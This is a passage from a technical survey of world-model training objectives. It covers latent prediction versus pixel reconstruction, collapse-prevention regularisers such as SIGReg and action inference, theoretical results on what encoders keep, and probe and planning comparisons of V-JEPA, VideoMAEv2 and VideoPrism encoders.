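Balestriero and LeCun address this by specifying the whole distribution. Their regulariser, SIGReg, pushes the representations of a batch towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. An encoder can't produce such a cloud if it has collapsed or if its outputs are $x$ and $x^2$. They chose this shape because they proved that, under certain assumptions, it is the best one when the representation's later task is unknown.

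Comparing a cloud in 192 dimensions with a Gaussian is hard to do directly, so SIGReg looks at it from many angles. LeWorldModel's version picks 1,024 random directions and projects the batch onto each one, which leaves a single number $h_n$ per frame. For each direction it then measures how far those numbers are from a standard bell curve:

$$T = \int w(t)\,\Big|\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\,\Big|^2 dt$$

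The sum is the characteristic function of the $N$ projected numbers, which determines their distribution. The bell curve's characteristic function is $e^{-t^2/2}$, and the weighting $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite. If every frame has the same representation, the sum has size 1 for every $t$, whereas $e^{-t^2/2}$ is only 0.14 at $t=2$, so the penalty is large. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the representations follow a bell curve when projected onto every possible direction, their full distribution is a multidimensional bell curve.

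LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together, without a slowly updated copy of the encoder or a stop-gradient. Its complete loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The model has 15 million weights and trains on one GPU in a few hours.

The guarantee assumes infinitely many directions and samples. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that, in practice, representations can pass the test without using all their dimensions. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 representations with 64 numbers each, confined them to a lower-dimensional space, and adjusted them to score as well as possible on SIGReg. Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32.

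SIGReg can miss a partial collapse because a random direction mixes many dimensions, so a flattened cloud of representations looks almost round from most angles. If the cloud fills only $r$ of its $d$ dimensions, the spread SIGReg measures varies across directions with a variance of $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$. Chance adds a variance of about $2/N$ in a batch of $N$ samples. Larger batches make the collapse easier to detect, but more directions don't. LeWorldModel uses 192 dimensions and batches of 128. If half its dimensions had collapsed, the collapse would contribute a variance of 0.010, against 0.016 from chance, so a single batch would show little sign of it.

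This doesn't mean LeWorldModel has collapsed. Training repeats the test thousands of times, so even a weak push adds up, and Maes and colleagues could read the positions of objects from the learned representations. But Das and Chaudhari found that real LeJEPA image features stayed far from a round cloud throughout training.

Das and Chaudhari also argue that a round Gaussian cloud is the wrong target, because a point's distance from the centre of such a cloud is unrelated to its direction. LeJEPA's other loss term, which pulls together the representations of different crops of one image, gives ambiguous images shorter vectors than clear ones, so the two terms conflict. They tested a replacement for SIGReg that matches the lengths and directions separately. On a 100-category image task, SIGReg reached 78.9% accuracy and the replacement reached 81.0%, or 80.0% when they also required lengths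 and directions to be independent. The experiments used images, so the conflict might matter less when the predictor forecasts the next frame of a video.

The claim that LeJEPA needs little tuning also looks weaker in their results, where accuracy on the same image task varied by up to 7.7 points with the choice of $\lambda$, although tuning one weight is still far easier than tuning six.

### Recovering the action from the change

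A model that learns from recorded actions can use the actions themselves to prevent collapse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, add a small network that has to work out which action the agent took from the difference between two consecutive representations:

$$\hat{a}_t = D(z_{t+1} - z_t), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{a}_t - a_t \rVert^2$$

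If the encoder collapsed, the difference would be zero after every action, and the decoder $D$ could do no better than guess the average. When Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero on Push-T, the model nearly collapsed and planning almost always failed. Performance was stable over a middle range of weights and fell again when the action term dominated. (In the full version the decoder recovers five successive actions from the change across all five steps.)

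Inferring the action is an old idea, and PLDM does it by giving its decoder both representations side by side. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this allows a shortcut. The predictor receives the action when it forecasts the next representation, so joint training might leave a trace of the action there, which the decoder could read without using the change in the scene. Giving the decoder the difference between the two representations instead makes this harder. It also worked better in all four of their simulated tasks, by 12.6 points on Push-T but by about one point or less on two others.

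The action term only encourages the encoder to keep information related to the agent's actions. An encoder that kept only the agent's position could satisfy it perfectly, and the prediction term wouldn't penalize this, since a representation with less in it is easier to predict. Probes on Push-T are consistent with this concern. The agent's position was easier to read from Delta-JEPA than from LeWorldModel, but the block's position was harder to read. In a task where a gripper carries a cube, however, the cube's position was much easier to read from Delta-JEPA, perhaps because the actions there move the cube directly. In the driving example, the action term would not encourage the encoder to keep information about a traffic light. The method also needs action labels, which ordinary internet video lacks.

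### Reconstructing pixels

Reconstruction needs none of these safeguards because its target is the video itself, which the encoder cannot change. If the encoder gave every clip the same output, the decoder could only produce an average picture, and the error would be large. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this as an advantage.

*VideoMAE* (2022) is the pixel version of V-JEPA's gap-filling. Its encoder receives the visible patches, and a small decoder takes their representations plus placeholders and draws the missing patches. The loss is the mean squared error between the drawn and the real pixels:

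$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{I}_i - I_i \rVert^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the real hidden patch and $\hat{I}_i$ is the network's reconstruction of it. VideoMAE hides the same patches in every frame. If the hidden patches changed between frames, the network could copy most of the missing pixels from the same spot a moment earlier and would learn little about the scene. *MAE-DFER* (2023), an adaptation for recognising facial expressions, explains that the repetition between frames is also why VideoMAE can hide 90% of a clip, compared with the usual 75% for still images.

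The only structural difference from V-JEPA 2 is the target, which is pixels instead of latent representations, but it changes what the encoder has to keep. A squared pixel error counts every pixel equally. In a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, an object 10 pixels square makes up 0.15% of the picture, so drawing it badly adds less to the loss than a slight error in the colour of the wall behind it. Latent prediction lets the encoder change how much each part of the frame counts, which can make the representation better or worse.

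Danijar Hafner's Dreamer models, up to the third version, apply reconstruction to a world model that takes actions. The model keeps a memory $h_t$ of earlier frames and actions, and the encoder combines it with the current frame $o_t$ to produce a code $z_t$. Leaving out refinements in the later versions, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\Vert\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

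The first term is the error in reconstructing the frame, and the second is the error in predicting the reward $r_t$. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, uses KL divergence to measure how far the encoder's probability distribution over codes, computed from the frame, is from the predictor's, computed before that frame is available.

That last term is a form of latent prediction, and by itself it would collapse like the others, since a constant code is easy to predict. The reconstruction and reward terms counteract this, so Dreamer has to reconstruct pixels during training even though it predicts in latent space.

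### Adding actions to a video model

To make V-JEPA 2 useful for planning, Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and replaced the gap-filling predictor with a new one of about 300 million weights, trained on recordings of a robot arm. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". Because the encoder is fixed, the targets can't collapse, so this stage needs no slowly updated copy of the encoder or extra penalty.

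The recordings came from Droid, a public collection of people operating the arm remotely. Each training example is a four-second clip sampled at four frames a second. The encoder processes every frame separately. An action is a list of seven numbers describing how the gripper changed between two frames: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far it opened or closed. The predictor also receives the gripper's current state. The training used no rewards and no labels for what the operator was trying to do. It included failed attempts, such as missed grasps, which are as useful as successful ones for learning what an action does.

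The loss has two parts. In one-step prediction, which researchers also call teacher forcing, the predictor receives the real encodings of the frames so far and predicts the next one. Writing $z_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ for everything up to time $t$, and leaving out the gripper state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{one-step}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{t=1}^{15} \lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_{\le t}, a_{\le t}) - z_{t+1} \rVert_1$$

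Planning relies on rollouts instead, so the other part of the loss runs a two-step rollout and checks where it ends:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rollout}} = \lVert \mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{pred}(z_1, a_1), a_2) - z_3 \rVert_1$$

Suppose the representation is just the gripper's position, and the gripper moves from 10 cm to 12 cm and then to 14 cm. The predictor's first output is 12.3. In one-step training, the program replaces this with the true value of 12 before the next prediction, which is 14.3, so the error is 0.3 each time. In a rollout, the next input is 12.3. If the predictor magnifies errors in its input by 1.5, it outputs 14.75, and the error is 0.75. The rollout loss includes this magnification, which one-step training never measures, so training on the rollout loss can reduce it. A two-step rollout can still miss errors that build up more slowly.

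Mur-Labadia and colleagues used the same procedure with V-JEPA 2.1, changing only the encoder and keeping the predictor's design. This makes encoders easy to compare, but the two-stage approach is limited because the encoder is fixed before training on robot data begins. If the encoder has dropped the exact angle of a gripper, training the predictor can't recover it. LeWorldModel's encoder also learns from the actions, so training can adapt it to the task, but it learns from only one environment at a time, such as 20,000 recordings of a block being pushed.

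## What the theory says is kept and what is lost

A predictor can't recover what the encoder drops, so it matters which details the training objective makes the encoder keep. Theorists have defined what a compressed state must contain for a given purpose. They have also solved simplified versions of the objectives in use to see what an encoder would keep. Most of the solvable versions are linear, meaning the encoder only takes weighted sums of its inputs, and a real network can behave differently.

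### Definitions of a sufficient state

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. It defines a good representation $Z$ of an input $X$ relative to some other quantity $Y$ that one wants to know. The best $Z$ minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing gives about another, and $\beta$ sets how many bits of storage a bit about $Y$ is worth. A good code stores little about the video and a lot about $Y$. Everything then depends on the choice of $Y$, which the definition leaves open. If $Y$ is the video a few minutes from now, a parked car's driver should remember the brick wall opposite and can forget the colour of the traffic light. If $Y$ is whether it is safe to pull out now, the driver needs the light and can forget the wall.

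Bisimulation uses reward to settle what matters. It measures how different two situations $s$ and $s'$ are for an agent that cares only about reward:

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big)$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward after action $a$. The second uses $W_d$ to measure how far apart the two sets of possible next situations are according to $d$ itself, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later differences less weight. If a robot earns a reward for putting any mug on a tray, two scenes that differ only in the mug's color are at distance zero, and the encoder may merge them. A red and a green traffic light are at a positive distance, because driving on has different consequences. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) traces the metric to work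 by Ferns and colleagues in 2004. In 2020 Amy Zhang and colleagues trained encoders to match it, and these were less affected by irrelevant distractions than encoders trained by reconstruction.

Value equivalence asks for less. Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined it in 2020 for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $V$. A learned model $\tilde m$ is equivalent to the real environment $m$ if, from every situation, both give the same expected reward plus later value:

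$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde m}\big[r + \gamma v(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[r + \gamma v(s')\big] \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in V$$

Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action. Suppose a thrown mug lands upright half the time, which is worth 1, and tips over otherwise, which is worth 0. A model that always predicts a single outcome worth 0.5 is value-equivalent, although no real throw ends that way. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known system based on a similar idea. According to Terver and colleagues, its latent space is trained only to predict policies, values and rewards, so it has no training signal to represent the rest of the board or screen.

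Grimm and colleagues also showed that each policy or value function added to the sets rules out some models. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only a model that matches the environment exactly is left. A reward-based state can therefore be small only if someone limits the goals in advance.

### What reconstruction learns first

A model that learns by latent prediction or reconstruction has no reward signal, so its objective determines what information it keeps. With a linear encoder and decoder, reconstruction reduces to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested how useful those directions are for recognising what is in a picture. They trained a classifier on small photographs that kept only the high-variance directions,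 which held 90% of the pixel variance, and it reached 45% accuracy. It reached 55% when the photographs kept only low-variance directions, which held 20% of the variance.

Autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, also learned the high-variance directions first in these experiments. They learned the low-variance directions exponentially more slowly, which may be why masked reconstruction needs such long training. The difference in speed was much smaller for images without a background, where the object accounts for most of the variance.

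Models trained on reconstruction can still learn useful features, though. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders that reconstructed images equally well, one of each pair with an extra classification objective. Their accuracy on a ten-category task ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A large enough representation can hold both the content needed for reconstruction and the content useful for classification, and including the latter hardly changes the reconstruction error. They also proved for the linear case that hiding patches can steer reconstruction towards useful features, while adding random Gaussian noise to the input never does. All these tests concern recognition, but planning requires knowing where things are, and a large object's position may well be among the high-variance content that reconstruction learns early.

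### One scene and three objectives

A small example shows how the objectives differ. Each frame contains three independent things: a flickering light with variance 9, redrawn at random every frame; a background with variance 4, which is fixed within a clip and differs between clips; and a ball whose position has variance 1 and moves by a known action at each step. The encoder can output only one number, scaled to variance 1 to prevent collapse. The errors below assume that this number encodes a single feature.

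| What the code keeps | Error in redrawing the frame | Error in predicting the next code | Share of the action left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| Background | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Ball | 13 | 0 | 0% |

The total variance is 14, so a code that captures the flicker leaves an error of 5, and reconstruction keeps the flicker. (If the decoder had to draw the next frame instead, the flicker would be useless and the background would win, with an error of 10.)

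Latent prediction discards the flicker because its present value doesn't help predict the next one. The best guess is the average, so the error is the full variance, 1. Even a code with only a tenth of its variance from the flicker has an error of 0.19. But the background and the ball can both be predicted perfectly, by copying the background and adding the action to the ball's position. So can any mixture of the two. In practice, latent prediction wrongly favors the background, because if the recorded actions explain the ball's movement slightly less than perfectly, the ball's error rises above zero, while the background still needs only copying.

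Inverse dynamics, which infers the action from two consecutive codes, keeps the ball because nothing else in the scene responds to the action. Without noise, a code that mixes in some background would work equally well, since the background cancels when the decoder subtracts one code from the next. With any noise in the code, encoding the ball alone works better because the action stands out more clearly.

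The size of the code also affects what is kept. With two uncorrelated numbers, latent prediction would keep both the ball and the background, but a third number would have to encode the flicker, because every number must vary independently and nothing else is left to fill it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a related trade-off in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*. They show that latent prediction amounts to approximating a large table of how often each situation and action leads to each next observation. The approximation is a simpler table, and the latent dimension sets its complexity. More dimensions allow a closer approximation but leave more to estimate from limited data. The resulting error limits how much worse a plan can be than the best available one.

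### When latent prediction beats reconstruction

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved both objectives exactly for linear models of images. Their data have some important directions and some that contain only noise. Training creates several altered versions of each image, and a number $\alpha$ measures how strongly the alterations shake the noise directions, where 1 means as much as they vary naturally. With unlimited data, each method finds the right features only if $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold. In the case with one important direction and one noise direction, and with alterations that otherwise leave the noise alone, the thresholds are:

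$$\alpha^2_{\text{latent}} = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}, \qquad \alpha^2_{\text{recon}} = \frac{\lambda}{\eta^2} - 1, \qquad \delta = \frac{s}{s+\theta}, \quad \eta^2 = \frac{s^2}{s+\theta}$$

Here $s$ is the variance of the important direction, $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise, and $\theta$ is the amount by which the alterations disturb the important direction. Only the threshold for reconstruction depends on $\lambda$. With $s=1$ and $\theta=0.25$, latent prediction needs $\alpha$ above 0.5 at any noise level. Reconstruction needs $\alpha$ above 3.2 if the noise has variance 9, but places no requirement on $\alpha$ if the noise has variance 0.5. The two thresholds are equal when the noise and the important direction have the same variance. Latent prediction therefore provably has the easier condition when irrelevant content dominates the picture, as it often does in real video, while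 reconstruction has the easier condition when the picture is clean.

Experiments with deep networks were consistent with this. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted photographs with noise, blur and pixelation. As the corruption went from mild to severe, accuracy fell by an average of 25% for a masked reconstruction model and by 10% and 12% for two latent-prediction models.

If the alterations leave the irrelevant content unchanged, latent prediction fails however much data it has, and reconstruction succeeds with more data only when that content is weak. In a world model, much of the alteration comes from the passage of time. The flicker changes completely from frame to frame, so latent prediction discards it easily, but the background doesn't change at all.

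Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, found a second advantage, which comes from the way training proceeds. They studied linear encoders with many layers and a stop-gradient on the target. Each feature has a regression coefficient $\rho$, which says how much of its value in the visible input carries over to the target. An encoder with $L$ layers ends up giving the feature this weight:

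$$w_{\text{latent}} = \rho^{L}, \qquad w_{\text{recon}} = \rho^{L/(L+1)}$$

With five layers, latent prediction gives a reliable feature ($\rho=0.9$) a weight of 0.59 and a noisy one ($\rho=0.5$) a weight of 0.03, while reconstruction gives them 0.92 and 0.56. Latent prediction thus nearly removes the noisy feature, and the effect grows with more layers. When Littwin and colleagues gave the noisier features a higher covariance with the target, reconstruction learned those first and latent prediction learned the reliable ones first. The proof requires very small, specially arranged starting weights, but simulations with ordinary random weights showed the same pattern.

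In video, $\rho$ is close to 1 for anything that hardly changes between frames. The preference that protects the encoder from noise therefore also biases it towards whatever stays still.

### The pull towards things that stand still

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) shows that a model can minimize every term in its loss while representing nothing about moving objects. Suppose the background contains many independent details that stay fixed during a clip but vary between clips. If the encoder copies only these details and the predictor returns its input unchanged, the prediction error is zero. The variance and covariance penalties are also zero, because the details vary between clips and are unrelated to one another.

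Sobal and colleagues compared latent prediction with reconstruction on a million short clips of a dot that moved by known actions over various backgrounds. They used a probe to read the dot's position from the predicted representations. When the background changed every frame, latent prediction did at least as well as reconstruction. When the background stayed fixed within each clip, latent prediction failed, even after they tried 100 settings for each condition. Reconstruction kept working until the background was more than one and a half times as bright as the dot.

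Another test, similar to the flicker, background and ball example, used frames with one dot that moved according to known actions, one that moved at random and one that never moved. The table gives the probe's typical position error in a square with sides of length 1, where always guessing the centre gives an error of about 0.3.

| Training objective | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
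|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction, variance and covariance penalties | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Latent prediction, contrast with other clips | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |

Both kinds of latent prediction encoded the stationary dot but did poorly on the one the agent controlled. Inverse dynamics encoded only the controlled dot. Reconstruction encoded both, but the test favors it because the frame contains only three equally conspicuous dots. The representation had 512 numbers and each dot needs two, so lack of room doesn't explain what latent prediction left out.

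Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dashcam video might encode the clouds but not the traffic. They propose giving the model the differences between frames, which would remove a fixed background along with any useful information in it, or adding layers that work at different speeds. The problem is probably milder for a model trained in a single simulator, such as LeWorldModel. If every clip has the same background, the background has no variance for the encoder to exploit.

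### Details that are needed but unpredictable

Pendharkar built the opposite case, an artificial traffic light that the agent can neither predict nor influence but that determines the right action. In each 12-by-12 image, a corner patch shows one of two values, redrawn at random at every step, over a background that moves predictably. The agent earns a reward if its action matches the patch.

After training by latent prediction, a probe read the patch with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the predictor actions or adding an inverse-dynamics objective raised this to 52%. The representation still held plenty of other information, so the encoder had not collapsed. Enlarging it from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised accuracy only from 51% to 56%. Reconstruction kept the patch perfectly, but it also kept everything irrelevant. An encoder that also learned to predict the reward kept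 the patch perfectly and dropped features that didn't affect the reward.

Reward labels on 2% of the training steps brought accuracy to 77%. Pendharkar presents this as evidence that the remedy needs few labels, but a model that misreads nearly a quarter of traffic lights is still too inaccurate for driving.

The patch is an extreme case because it changes at random at every step. In another of Pendharkar's environments, latent prediction recovered the detail as the detail became more persistent. A real traffic light stays the same colour for many frames, so it resembles the patch less than a pedestrian's sudden turn or a skid on ice does.

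### The right information at the wrong distances

A representation can contain everything a task needs and still mislead a planner that measures straight-line distances. *Social-JEPA* (2026) includes a short proof that if an encoder and predictor reach zero error, one can multiply the representation by any invertible matrix, adjust the predictor to match, and still have zero error. Suppose the representation holds a cup's position, and the matrix stretches the left–right coordinate tenfold. Measured by squared distance, a plan that misses the goal by 1 cm sideways then scores 100, and one that misses by 3 cm in depth scores 9, so the planner picks the plan that ends farther from the goal.

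Requiring the representations to form a round cloud, as LeWorldModel does, removes most of this freedom. Only rotations and reflections remain, and they don't change distances. But a round cloud has the same spread in every direction, so if half the numbers describe the background, the background accounts for half of a typical distance. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) concludes more generally that accurate prediction does not by itself make a latent state ready for planning.

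### How errors compound in a rollout

A planner also relies on predictions several steps ahead, and Terver and colleagues derive how quickly these can go wrong. Let $\delta$ be the largest error the predictor makes in one step from a true representation, and let $\Lambda$ be its Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. At each step the predictor magnifies the old error and adds a new one, so

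$$\epsilon_{k+1} \le \Lambda\,\epsilon_k + \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \epsilon_H \le \delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H - 1}{\Lambda - 1}$$

If $\Lambda$ is exactly 1, the bound is $H\delta$. With a fresh error of up to 1 mm per step, the limits are:

| Lipschitz constant | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 mm | 4.5 mm | 4.9 mm |
| 1 | 5 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| 1.5 | 13 mm | 113 mm | 6.6 m |

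Below 1 the error levels off, at 5 mm in this case, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Terver and colleagues show that the bound is tight by constructing a simple predictor that reaches it at every step. They also prove that the error must grow exponentially if the predictor magnifies differences in every direction and the first error is large enough. A similar rule holds for predictors that use several past frames. Terver and colleagues expect the error to grow exponentially in ordinary networks unless training specifically restrains them.

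An accurate model cannot have $\Lambda$ below 1, because some objects stay put. Two cups 10 cm apart on a table are still 10 cm apart ten steps later, but a predictor with $\Lambda = 0.8$ would place them at most 1.1 cm apart. The guaranteed error bound therefore grows at least linearly with the number of steps until the camera supplies a new frame.

All of this holds whether the model predicts in pixels or in latent space. A latent model has an advantage only if dropping unpredictable detail makes $\delta$ or $\Lambda$ smaller.

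### Averages of possible futures

Some uncertainty about the future remains however good the predictor is. If a car could go either way at a fork, a network trained on squared error predicts the average of the two futures, because the mean of the possible outcomes minimizes the expected squared error. Predicting representations instead of pixels removes the blurry picture but not the averaging. V-JEPA 2 uses absolute error, which favours the median of each number in the representation over the mean, but it still gives one prediction for several possible futures.

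Predicting the average outcome can lead a planner to the wrong action. Suppose the goal is at 10 cm. Plan A ends at 0 or 10 cm with equal probability, and plan B always ends at 6 cm. The average for A is 5 cm, so the planner chooses B, even though only A can reach the goal. B would be the right choice if getting close had value, but it usually has none when the task is to get through a door.

The encoder could drop whatever is uncertain, which works for leaves but not for a door that may be locked. LeCun's extra input $z$ lets the predictor output one future for each value of $z$, but the planner must then consider all of them. Another option is to predict a probability distribution. *VJEPA* (2026), a variational JEPA separate from Meta's V-JEPA, predicts one over the next representation. A single bell curve can show that plan A is uncertain, but its peak is still at 5 cm. The paper leaves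 predictors with several peaks to future work.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, change what the planner asks of the predictor. During training, their predictor receives the true future representation with random noise added, together with the past frames and the actions, and learns to remove the noise. To judge a plan, the program adds noise to the goal $g$ and has the predictor clean it up, given the plan's actions $a$ and the context $c$. The score, or energy, is the remaining error, summed over several noise levels $\tau$ with weights $\lambda_\tau$:

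$$E(a \mid g) = \sum_{\tau} \lambda_\tau\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f(g_\tau, \tau \mid c, a) - g \big\rVert^2$$

If the actions could lead to the goal, the predictor restores the noisy goal well because it is one of the possible futures. With moderate noise around 10 cm, the predictor would return something near 10 for plan A and nearer 6 for plan B. At the highest noise level the goal is unrecognisable, so the predictor can only return the average future, and the score becomes the usual squared distance. Hu and colleagues prove that this is the limiting case and that, with the right weights over all noise levels, the energy bounds how improbable the goal is under the plan.

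They tested this in a simulated room where a wall had two doorways, one of them blocked at random without the planner knowing which. The goal was just beyond the wall, between the doorways. Their planner reached it in 86% of 50 trials, against 38% for DINO-WM, which compares a predicted representation with the goal. Their own predictor reached only 42% when they read it at the highest noise level, so most of the gain came from the scoring. The two ways of scoring did equally well when the planner could be sure which door was open, but their method's advantage rose to 44 percentage points as the odds of either door being open approached even.

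The method also predicts the end of a plan in one pass, so it has no rollout in which errors could compound. However, its range is fixed in training. In a test on robot-arm recordings, a predictor trained to look half a second ahead ranked actions barely better than chance for a goal one second away, while one trained to look two seconds ahead did better. The score also measures only the chance of reaching the goal, so if plan A's other outcome were a fall off the table, the planner would need a separate penalty to account for it.

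### Whether a capable agent must contain a world model

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that someone could recover the model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that pushing a switch turns on a lamp 70% of the time. The agent may aim for the lamp to come on at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or more than $k$ times, and its first move shows which aim it has chosen. As $k$ increases, a competent agent switches from the second aim to the first when $k$ is near 70, which reveals the probability. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable and the goals get longer. The proof gives no such guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate goals.

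The theorem supports the view that general competence requires prediction, but it has little bearing on compression. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states that the agent observes completely, so there is no video to compress and no encoder to choose. The goals can also concern any transition, so the agent cannot safely discard any detail. An agent with narrower goals would need to model only what those goals involve, much as a value-equivalent model does.

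The proof also applies to a policy that learned by trial and error and never runs a rollout, so the recovered model doesn't have to be a separate network that the agent consults. Both LeCun's planner and the direct policies he argues against would contain a world model by this standard if they were general enough, so the theorem can't show which is the better way to build one.

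## What tests of the representations find inside them

If the theory carries over to real networks, an encoder trained by latent prediction should ignore noise better than one trained by reconstruction, and it may favour stationary things over moving ones. Researchers check this by training probes on frozen encoders and measuring how prediction errors change during strange events.

### Four encoders on damaged video

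*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four frozen encoders with about 300 million weights each. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 learned by latent prediction. VideoMAEv2, the successor to VideoMAE, learned by reconstructing pixels, and Google's VideoPrism learned partly by matching videos to their captions. Each encoder got the same kind of probe, trained to name the action in clips from Something-Something v2, a collection of more than 220,000 short videos of people handling objects. Many of its 174 classes, such as pushing something to the left and pushing it to the right, look alike in a single frame. On undamaged clips, the probe was right 71.8% of the time with V-JEPA 2.1, 70.1% with V-JEPA 2, 51.8% with VideoMAEv2 and 29.9% with VideoPrism.

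Alrasheed and colleagues then damaged the clips with snow, blur, random bright and dark pixels and three other kinds of corruption. V-JEPA 2.1 kept the largest share of its accuracy on five of the six, as the theory predicts for latent prediction when irrelevant content is strong. The sixth, which warps the picture, ruined every model's accuracy.

The patch dropout test cut each clip into blocks 16 pixels square and two frames deep and blanked out half of them at random. V-JEPA 2.1 still reached 46.1%, while VideoPrism fell to 2.7%, even though VideoPrism's features changed less. The cosine similarity between VideoPrism's features for the clean and damaged clips, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed above 0.98.

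Cosine similarity can stay high under noise because most of a representation may be the same for every clip. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers. The first is always 100, and the second is +1 for a push to the left and −1 for a push to the right. If noise flips the sign of the second number, a probe for the direction of the push gets every clip wrong, but the cosine similarity is 0.9998. A representation that changes little under noise is therefore not necessarily a good one.

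VideoPrism was also less accurate before any damage, scoring 20.6% on a similar set of undamaged clips, where V-JEPA 2.1 scored 63.6%. Relative to these scores, V-JEPA 2.1 kept nearly three quarters of its accuracy under patch dropout, and VideoPrism kept about an eighth. Patch dropout resembles V-JEPA's training task, but this can't be the whole explanation for V-JEPA 2.1's advantage, because VideoMAEv2 trains on hidden patches too. In a repeat of the test on first-person kitchen videos, VideoMAEv2 fell to 8.8% while V-JEPA 2.1 kept 61.1%.

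### Pretended actions and reversed video

Something-Something v2 includes clips of people pretending to do things, such as pouring from an empty jug or closing a hand just short of a cup. These may differ from the real action by only a few pixels, where a fingertip does or doesn't touch something. On 1,992 such clips in 22 classes, both V-JEPA models, which predict latent representations, beat VideoMAEv2 in almost every class, although VideoMAEv2 reconstructs pixels and might be expected to capture such differences. The gap was wider in the classes that depend on seeing contact, but this comparison is rough because Alrasheed and colleagues sorted the classes by the verb in the label. The main result is evidence that latent prediction doesn't simply discard small details. Contact determines what happens next, so representing it helps a model predict the rest of the clip.

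Reversing a clip leaves every frame intact and changes only the order. An encoder that represents motion should turn "pushing left to right" into something like its opposite. Alrasheed and colleagues score this as

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{sem}} \times (1 - \cos_{\text{rev}})$$

where $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the share of the probe's changed answers that name the opposite action, and $\cos_{\text{rev}}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of the original and the reversed clip. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism.

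Most of the gap to VideoPrism comes from the second factor. In the kitchen videos, 77% of the changed answers were opposites with V-JEPA 2, compared with 61% with VideoMAEv2 and 43% with VideoPrism. Those differences are much smaller than ninefold. Even so, the result is evidence against the worry that latent prediction encodes only what stands still, at least for an encoder trained on varied natural video.

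The four encoders also learned from different videos, which could explain some of the differences between them. To test this, Alrasheed and colleagues added the original V-JEPA, which trained on about 2 million clips, compared with 22 million for V-JEPA 2. The two did almost equally well on Something-Something v2 (70.3% and 70.1%) and were about equally sensitive to reversal, though V-JEPA 2 was 9 points better on the kitchen videos. So the amount of data doesn't explain the sensitivity to reversal. The type of data, resolution and clip length also differ between the models, and ruling out their effects would require training all the encoders from scratch under the same conditions.

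### Planning with the same four encoders

Alrasheed and colleagues then added a predictor of the same design, with about 3.2 million weights, to each frozen encoder and used it to plan in Meta-World, a simulator of a robot arm on a table. The predictors learned from demonstrations of opening a drawer and closing a door, and the tests added a third task, opening a window, that was not in their training. The system used the cross-entropy method to search for actions five steps ahead and replanned every three steps. Some trials used clean images, and others added random noise, snow or patch dropout.

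The first column of numbers in the table gives the average error when a linear probe reads the object's position, as a check that the encoders could represent the scene at all.

| Encoder | Position error (mm) | Clean images (of 60) | Damaged images (of 180) | New task (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 11.4 | 59 | 83 | 35 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 9.8 | 58 | 40 | 34 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 18.3 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
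| VideoPrism | 20.8 | 19 | 12 | 5 |

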